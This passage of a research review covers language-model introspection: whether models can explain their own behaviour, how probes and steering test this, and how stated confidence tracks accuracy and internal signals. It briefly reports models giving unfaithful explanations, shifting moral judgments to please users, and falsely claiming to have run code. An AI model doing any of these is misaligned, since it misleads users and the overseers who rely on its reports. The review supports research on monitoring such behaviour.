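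The first term rewards the correct reply *e* to a question *q* such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The second term penalises the model when its ordinary answers *y* to prompts *x* differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't stop it. For example, the original model might switch from B to A without a hint, while the trained model answers A either way. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would still predict a switch. On new questions where descriptions of the two models' behavior would differ, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its own current behavior 79% of the time for hints on MMLU and 82% for moral judgments about Reddit stories, which the prompt framed in the first or third person. They matched 63% of the time for decisions to refuse a request, where the prompt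 changed the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted further, and its explanations matched the original model's behavior better than its own.

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They checked that the model's new behavior had not simply become easier for outside models to predict. They also replaced activity inside the network at many positions and compared the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the explanation prompt contains the original question, but the difference suggests the coupled model reuses more of the computation behind its answers when it explains them.

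Coupling seems to depend mainly on the labels staying close enough to the model's current behavior. To test this, the researchers rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched that behavior and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or less, the explanations fitted neither the current model nor the original one.

That 70% is not a general threshold. In another experiment, Qwen was trained on labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's original labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's. Wrong labels from a real model may do less harm than random ones because they still contain patterns that the two models share. Guo and colleagues report that varying the learning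 rate produced some evidence against their account, so agreement with the labels is probably not the only factor.

Coupling would be useful to developers because they often continue training a model after collecting labels. In one test, Guo and colleagues taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions alongside the usual training on hints. The model never saw an explanation for a nonsense question, yet for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on, it correctly described how removing a hint would affect its answer. A model that had learned to explain hints but had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance. This is good evidence that a model's explanations can change along with its behavior, but each model learned about only one kind of cue.

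### Causes found in ordinary conversations

Someone who asks whether a hint mattered already suspects the hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for causes nobody planted. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior.
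3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the function's output, although the code adds the two numbers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted".

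Each experiment can become a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues drop the cases in between. The "no" questions are not trivial, because they come from edits that the investigating model selected as worth testing.

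They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so it could not have learned the skill by copying a stronger investigator. They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In every test case the model had followed the hint, and in half of them it would have given the same answer without it. The table shows the accuracy implied by their reported error rates, along with the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no training on the target.

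| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested MMLU answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested MMLU answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

This transfer is broader than what Hase and Potts found with Counterfactual Simulation Training. However, their method trains a model to mention the influence without being told what it is, while CHIVE's questions name it. In three of the four rows, an outside model that only read the conversation still did better than the trained model did on itself.

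The untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every question, whether or not the hint had mattered. In Li and colleagues' study, the same model had predicted a change only 0.4% of the time. Its replies evidently depended more on how the researchers asked the question than on any knowledge of what it would do.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the written reports that CHIVE produces to train the models to answer open questions such as "Why did you answer B?" This worked less well. The only clear success was the 397-billion-parameter model on hints, where its accuracy in judging whether to attribute its answer to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Most of that gain came from the moral questions. On MMLU, the model attributed its answer to the hint in 70% of the cases where the hint had mattered, up from 38%, but also in 29% of the cases where it hadn't, up from 3%. Qwen3-8B did not improve.

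On new conversations, the trained models' written explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones. The explanations often predicted that a specific change would alter the behaviour, and these predictions were often wrong. A reader who can already make a decent guess from the conversation may therefore be worse off with such an explanation.

Finally, Karvonen and colleagues ran the privileged access test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 questions about itself or the same number about the other. Each model then predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. A penalty for changes in behavior, similar to the one in the coupling study, kept Qwen's ordinary responses almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

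### Why the results conflict

Li and colleagues had used the same pair of models and reported privileged access. Part of the conflict between the two studies comes from how Li and colleagues interpreted their hint results. In both studies, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's behaviour. The results differ only for Qwen's behaviour, which Llama predicted poorly in Li and colleagues' hint task but as well as Qwen did in CHIVE.

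Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why, but they offer two possible reasons. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, as Binder and colleagues' failure to find it with hints would suggest. Or a model may have to learn what the target tends to do before it can benefit from privileged access. That takes little data when there is a single kind of hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough to cover thousands of different behaviors.

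The length of the responses could also matter. Li and colleagues asked about a one-letter answer, which a network can plausibly work out internally, whereas CHIVE asked about features of long responses. Binder and colleagues' models also succeeded on short outputs and failed on long ones. CHIVE also showed both models the target's full response and told them how often the behavior occurred, so an outside model had more information. Li and colleagues describe giving the explainer only the question and its hint.

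The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about it in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy. Part of the training used questions made with CHIVE's method. The researchers then tested whether the observer could tell when the assistant had, for example, shifted a moral judgment to please a user or falsely claimed to have run code.

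The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of the behavior scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 0.684 and 0.647.

Those two scores are surprisingly low. Qwen scored 0.776 before any of this training, when the researchers just asked the assistant about its own conduct. An outside model with no training on Qwen scored 0.828 from the transcript alone. The two cross-trained models may therefore have been poor at the task or learned badly from the data, and a fair comparison needs their scores before training. The researchers also tested only one target, so no reverse comparison can rule out a difference in ability. They acknowledge that the observer may be modelling the assistant's visible behaviour without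 being able to report internal states that don't affect it. Planting a concept in the network's activity and asking about it would test this more directly.

One experiment could settle the conflict by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, using Li and colleagues' hint questions in CHIVE's format, and then varying one condition at a time. If self-simulation explains Qwen's advantage, that advantage should be largest when the answer is a single letter that the predictor can't see, and shrink when the target writes a long response or the predictor can see the answer. If CHIVE had too little data, each model should gain an advantage in predicting itself as the training set grows.

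The experiment would also need a third model as a target. If Llama predicts that model as poorly as it predicts Qwen, its poor predictions come from difficulty with the task, not a lack of access to Qwen. The experiment should also include a close relative of Qwen as a predictor, since Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself. If the relative predicts Qwen as well as Qwen predicts itself, the advantage comes from similarity between the networks, and a developer could get the same benefit by training a separate, closely related model to give the explanations.

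## Checking explanations against activity inside the network

An explanation can predict a model's answers and still describe the wrong process. Comparing predictions with answers won't reveal this, because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also record the network's activity while it answers, and change that activity to see the effect.

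### Reading activity and changing it

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 activations, or about 131,000 per token. Nobody can tell what these numbers mean just by looking at them, so researchers look for patterns that correlate with something they understand.

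A probe is a simple classifier that detects one such pattern. In the Mars example, a researcher could record activations while the model reads many questions, half of them with a user's suggestion. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for questions with a suggestion and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe then works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the user made a suggestion.

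The model may not use the information that a probe detects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about its own probes, one of which identifies whether a step in a word problem adds, subtracts or multiplies. If a network has read "I think it's B", its activity will probably reflect the remark even if the remark doesn't affect its answer.

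To find out whether a pattern matters, researchers have to change it. A common method, called steering, subtracts the average activations of one group of questions from those of the other, which gives a direction *v*. Researchers then add a multiple of *v* to the activations during a new run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the Mars example, a negative α would weaken the pattern associated with a suggestion while leaving the remark in the prompt. If the model then went back to answering "carbon dioxide", that pattern had helped produce the answer "nitrogen", and an explanation that mentioned only nitrogen's stability left out a cause. The researcher would also need to test an equally large change in an unrelated direction, because any large enough change can alter an answer.

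### How a model adds two numbers

Arithmetic is a useful case because the method schools teach has definite steps. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and that these representations play a causal role in addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers, a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm.

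A dial with ten positions gives a simplified idea of how this could work. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, start at 6 and turn the dial nine places, which leads to 5. A network can calculate the new position from the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Nothing in this calculation corresponds to carrying a 1.

Suppose someone asks one of these models how it got 95, and it replies that it added 6 and 9, wrote down 5 and carried the 1. A person would explain the sum that way, but the network found the answer differently. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. As long as the model adds correctly, any test based on predicting its answers would miss this kind of error, because carrying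 gives the same sums. The error could show up only in the model's wrong answers or in its internal activity.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Probes can also test whether a model is leaning toward an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and used them to predict the final answer. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the models (guessing gives 0.5) and the average effect of written reasoning on accuracy.

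| Question | Probe score before the reasoning | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78% and 80% |
| Is this behavior socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 86% and 86% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72% and 82% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 69% and 78% |

Cox and colleagues point out that the answer was generally harder to predict where reasoning helped more. The sports questions only partly fit this pattern, because reasoning helped about as much as on the logic questions, yet the answer was much easier to predict beforehand. The model may start with a guess that the reasoning sometimes corrects. If the reasoning corrected one answer in ten, a probe that detected the first guess would still predict most of the final answers.

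An answer that probes can read early can still change later. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version, and every model changed more than half of its answers. This may not show that models rely on their own reasoning, since in Garcia's experiments they often followed a finished chain of reasoning that someone else supplied, whether or not they followed their own.

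Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions, which changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing would on yes-or-no questions. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, but under steering it claimed that he is a basketball player and reversed its verdict. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the new answer didn't follow from it, which suggests that models can reach an answer without relying on the reasoning. However, the researchers acknowledge that steering may have influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, because it continued while the model wrote its final answer. Steering rarely changed the answers of the one model they tried that was trained to reason.

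Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models, but they studied decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, instead of answers to questions. Probes predicted these decisions with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning. Some of these predictions may have been easy. If a user asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, a probe could detect the mismatch before the model has decided anything.

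At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In the song example, Qwen3-4B had originally written that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it toward using tools, it wrote that the user must have wanted the volume function and set the volume to 100. Steering made the model call a tool in 62 of 100 such cases on one benchmark. Two language models classified the new reasoning and gave the same label in 58 of the 62 cases. In 53 of those, both labelled the reasoning as relying on invented facts, settings or user intentions.

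Steering works here like a planted hint, because the researchers know what changed the decision and can see that the model gives other reasons in its explanation. But unlike a hint in the prompt, steering adds no text that the model could cite, so it is less surprising that the explanation leaves out the real cause.

The same experiment is evidence that the reasoning affected whether the model called a tool. Steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning had no effect, the two figures should have been similar. Part of the difference may be due to the longer text, which gave the steering more tokens to act on.

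How early an answer becomes readable also depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with a monitor that read only the text. On MMLU questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. Stopping the model once a probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy, but at most 30% on difficult GPQA questions. Passages where a model backtracked or seemed to have a sudden insight occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes' readings shifted sharply. These passages tend to appear when the model is really uncertain, although Zhao and colleagues had found that many written steps make no difference to the answer.

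Garcia interrupted a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer. The model was right 14% of the time after the second step and 27% after the third, and it reached 56% only when the chain was complete. A model that had settled on its answers at the start would have scored close to 56% throughout, so the result is direct evidence that an answer can form while a model is writing out its reasoning.

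### Planting a concept and asking about it

Steering can also test what a model reports about itself, because the researchers know what they put into the network. Anthropic calls its version concept injection. The procedure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* has four steps:

1. Record the activations just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a pattern for "bread".
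2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activity, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the pattern in some trials and nothing in others.
4. Count a hit only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identifies it correctly.

The trials without an injection in the third step measure how often the model reports an injection when there was none. The order in the fourth step matters because a strong injection can make the model start writing about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text.

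With the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials each, so their true false-alarm rates are probably below 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to refuse fewer requests, often reported a thought when there was none, so their hits are much weaker evidence of detection.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the injection makes the model say yes to anything, but the same patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. The second was that the model claims to notice a thought as an excuse to write about the word, so the researchers told it to name any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

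Even so, the best model missed about four out of five injections after being told what to look for. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injected concept. Other details in its reports may also be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as standing out unnaturally, which the researchers couldn't check in this experiment.

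The model also never encounters injected patterns in training, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity might be enough to notice one. But a user's remark about Mars produces normal activity. To report the remark's influence, a model would have to recognize that this particular activity had changed its answer.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers came closer to asking Claude for an explanation. They showed it an unrelated sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced it to reply "bread". They then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept it as intended when the researchers had added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity before the forced reply. Adding the pattern afterwards had no similar effect, so Claude's answer seems to have depended on its earlier internal activity. However, the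 reason it then gave for why bread had come to mind was made up.

### Ratings of internal states

Injected concepts are either present or absent, but many internal states vary by degree. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a model's numerical ratings of its own state track these variations. They trained probes on four contrasts, including happy versus sad and interested versus bored, using the model's answers to neutral questions when it was told to adopt one attitude or the other. The labels describe patterns in the network's activity, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

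In 40 conversations of ten turns each, they asked Llama-3.2-3B to rate itself from 0 to 9 after every turn. They compared each rating with what the probe had measured before the question. The numbers that the model wrote were nearly useless, since depending on the contrast it used on average only one to four different values. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated a rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

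$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot P(i)$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8 in one turn, and 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 in the next. It writes "7" both times, but the rating calculated from these probabilities rises from 7.2 to 7.4.

The rank correlations between these ratings and the probe scores ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.17. Steering toward one end of a contrast also moved the ratings in the expected direction. The model's output therefore contained information about its internal state that a user who saw only "7" would miss.

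It is less clear whether this counts as self-knowledge. The conversation was still in the prompt, so the model could have judged how interested its own replies sounded, as any reader could. Steering a network toward "happy" may also raise its happiness rating just by making cheerful text more probable. The experiment did not apply Anthropic's rule that the model must notice the state before mentioning it. The two measures also sometimes diverged, as when happiness ratings rose over the ten turns while the probe's readings stayed almost flat.

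### Turning activity into words

A probe can find only what researchers have trained it to look for. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a broader method, the Jacobian lens, which they take from a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on "verbalizable representations". The lens translates activations into the words that they incline the model to produce, either immediately or later on. For layer ℓ of a network whose last layer is *L*, it uses

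$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The first formula measures the average effect, over ordinary text, of a small change at one token in layer ℓ on the last layer at that token and all later tokens. The second applies this average effect to the activations and passes the result through *W*<sub>U</sub>, the network's usual final step for turning activations into word probabilities. Each word corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and these directions together form the J-space.

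If the lens showed words such as "user" and "suggested" while a model was writing about the stability of nitrogen, that would suggest the explanation had left something out. Wang and colleagues automate a related comparison. They divide each chain of thought into five parts and measure how closely the activity in each layer matches words that distinguish faithful chains from unfaithful ones. In one dataset, the words associated with faithful chains included "text", "provided" and "assess". A classifier then uses these measurements to label new chains.

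Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. Across five datasets, the method averaged 74.9% with activity from Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with activity from Llama-3.1-8B, while the best alternatives reached 65.5% and 64.4%. Language models that judged the text alone averaged 57.5% and 50.2%, and one of them scored 42.5% on the dataset with planted hints. These judges had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap considerably.

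A more serious problem is that, for most of the chains, the method records activity in a small model reading the reasoning, not in the model that wrote it. Wang and colleagues took finished text from other models and fed it through Qwen or Llama. The detector may still be useful, but in these cases it can't show how the original model reached its answer.

The labels are another weak point. In the dataset with hints, a chain counts as faithful if its text acknowledges the hint. For the other four datasets, expert annotators decided which chains were faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't determine faithfulness by reading an explanation, so a classifier trained on the annotators' labels may learn to detect what looks unfaithful to a careful reader.

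Labels for internal patterns can be wrong too. Anthropic's researchers warn that the pattern they call "bread" may represent other things in the model. When Li and colleagues trained Llama to describe its own features, the descriptions matched the real activity only loosely. If an explanation contradicts a researcher's label for a pattern, the label may be wrong.

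## How well stated confidence matches accuracy and internal signals

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and with signals from the model itself, such as how often it repeats an answer when asked again. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. If it gives the same wrong date for a treaty in all ten runs, with a stated confidence of 100%, its confidence matches its consistency but not its accuracy. If another model gives 70% confidence for every treaty and gets 70% of the dates right, its confidence is calibrated, even though it may repeat the same date for some treaties and give different dates for others each time.

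### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If *n* is the number of answers and *n*<sub>b</sub> the number in group *b*, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

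Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% for 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 60% for the other 100, of which 55 are right. Its calibration error is

$$\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.90 - 0.60| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60 - 0.55| = 0.175$$

The result depends on how researchers group predictions, so small differences between papers mean little. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts the same number of predictions in each group.

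Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

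$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a model gets its lowest average score by stating the probability it actually assigns. The table compares the model in the example with two others that also get 115 of the 200 answers right.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for half of its answers and 60% for the rest, as above | 0.175 | 0.290 | 0.53 |
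| 57.5% every time | 0 | 0.244 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every right answer, 50% for every wrong one | 0.443 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

The second model has no calibration error because exactly 57.5% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a system that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always states 50%. The third model is badly calibrated, yet a reader who learned to accept its answers at 60% and reject them at 50% would never make a mistake.

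### Ways to get a confidence out of a model

Researchers have used at least five methods.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability that the network assigned to its answer | Many commercial models don't reveal it |
| Self-evaluation | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True" | Models tend to find their own answers plausible |
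| Agreement among samples | Ask the question ten times and take the share of the most common answer | It needs ten runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| Stated number | Ask for a probability from 0 to 100 | Many models mostly give numbers near the top of the scale |
| Hedging words | Look for phrases such as "probably" or "I think" | The phrases have no fixed numerical meaning |

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the models could see the options labeled with letters. Without the letters, probability can be split between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration improved with model size and worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Models trained on human preferences looked poorly calibrated, but this was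 largely fixed on several tests by a temperature adjustment, which rescales all of a model's probabilities by the same rule.

They also trained two models of similar ability to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, which is early, weak evidence that models have privileged access to what they know.

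Tian and colleagues tested five models trained on human preferences, comparing agreement among ten sampled answers with the model's stated confidence. The table shows their results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy of the accepted answers as more are accepted, starting with the most confident, so higher is better.

| Model | ECE from samples | ECE from stated number | Selective accuracy from samples | Selective accuracy from stated number |
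|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The stated numbers were better calibrated for all five models, the result Tian and colleagues emphasize. But for three models, the numbers were less useful for choosing which answers to accept. Part of that difference may come from the answers themselves, since the most common of ten answers is more likely to be right than a single one.

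Calibration was also much worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.350 there. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced the error to 0.198, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. Writing out reasoning first did not improve calibration. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

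### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 new four-option questions. Some required precise calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for things a model was unlikely to know, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel or the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which almost always stated either about 25% or at least 80%, was the worst, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

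These scores partly reflect accuracy. Someone who is right with frequency *a* and states *a* as their confidence in every answer gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*) without separating any right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, which would give 0.143, and its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which would give 0.208, and their actual score was about half that. The volunteer was therefore better than Gemini at knowing which answers to trust, although one person can't represent people in general, and a web search often reveals whether an answer is reliable.

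The questions meant to be unknowable are flawed. The strongest models stated about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, while the volunteer was right 28% of the time. If models can do much better than chance, the wrong options probably contain clues to the right answer, and the test doesn't measure how models behave when they can't know the answer.

Other tests found more serious overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents that answer questions. In the clean version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average stated confidence of 98.5%. At that confidence, about 2 should have been wrong, but 21 were. When the evidence was buried, the model stated at least 90% confidence for 22 of its 26 wrong answers, so reviewing only the answers below 90% would have caught four errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was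 close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 performed second best but had a calibration error of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time and had an error of 0.13. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. That difference matters to anyone who accepts confident answers without checking them.

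### A confidence signal stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated a question that accuracy figures can't answer: whether a model evaluates its answer only when asked for its confidence, or has already done so. The study mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then a line break, then a request to rate its confidence. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model's activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

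Steering the activity at the line break still raised or lowered the rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. The researchers also replaced the line-break activity for a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no comparable shift.

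In another test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked information from passing between certain tokens. Blocking it from the line break to the token that produces the rating changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from the question and answer to that token changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to store an evaluation soon after it finishes the answer and use it later for the rating. The researchers consider this the main route, but not necessarily the only one. When they corrupted the answer and restored only the activity at the line break, the ratings recovered only partly.

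The stored evaluation differs from token probability. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Another comparison in the paper gives about 75% for the line break, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The stored evaluation did not make stated confidence a better guide to accuracy than token probabilities (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

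The stored signal predicts what the model will do next better than stated confidence does. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe at the line break, which comes before the request to check the answer, reached at least 0.89.

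The paper concludes that stated confidence is a "lossy readout" of what the network encodes about its own accuracy. That goes somewhat beyond this result, because the probe predicted the model's verdicts, not whether the answers were right. The probe did have some ability to predict whether the model would correct a wrong answer when revising it (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence and other outward signals did no better than chance.

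### When the stated number leaves out what the network encodes

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one probe to predict how often a model would solve a question in 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the second explained 85%. The probes' directions in the network's activity were nearly at right angles in every layer, with a cosine below 0.04.

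The network therefore encodes information about its chance of success, but its stated confidence seems to depend mostly on something else. However, how separate the two signals look depends on the method. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as a difference between average activations, the usual method for steering. The cosine between the directions then reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

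They attribute the negative value to reasoning, which they say interferes with the confidence signal. But in the prompt they print, they ask for the rating first, and they measured the activity before the model wrote anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem might have.

To correct the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar then steered it towards the first probe's estimate of the chance of success on each question. The table shows the results on MATH.

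| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper's text describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, which doesn't match these figures. A lower calibration error is weak evidence that the models now express an internal signal, since a model that always stated its average accuracy would have an error of zero. Stronger evidence is that confidence also moved closer to accuracy on individual questions, with the average gap for Qwen falling from 37 percentage points to 12. But the probe supplied the estimate, so a developer with access to the network could show users the probe's number instead.

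The experiment suggests that some overconfidence occurs because the network doesn't use information it already contains. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this with evidence that calibration training strengthens the link between an existing internal signal and the stated confidence.

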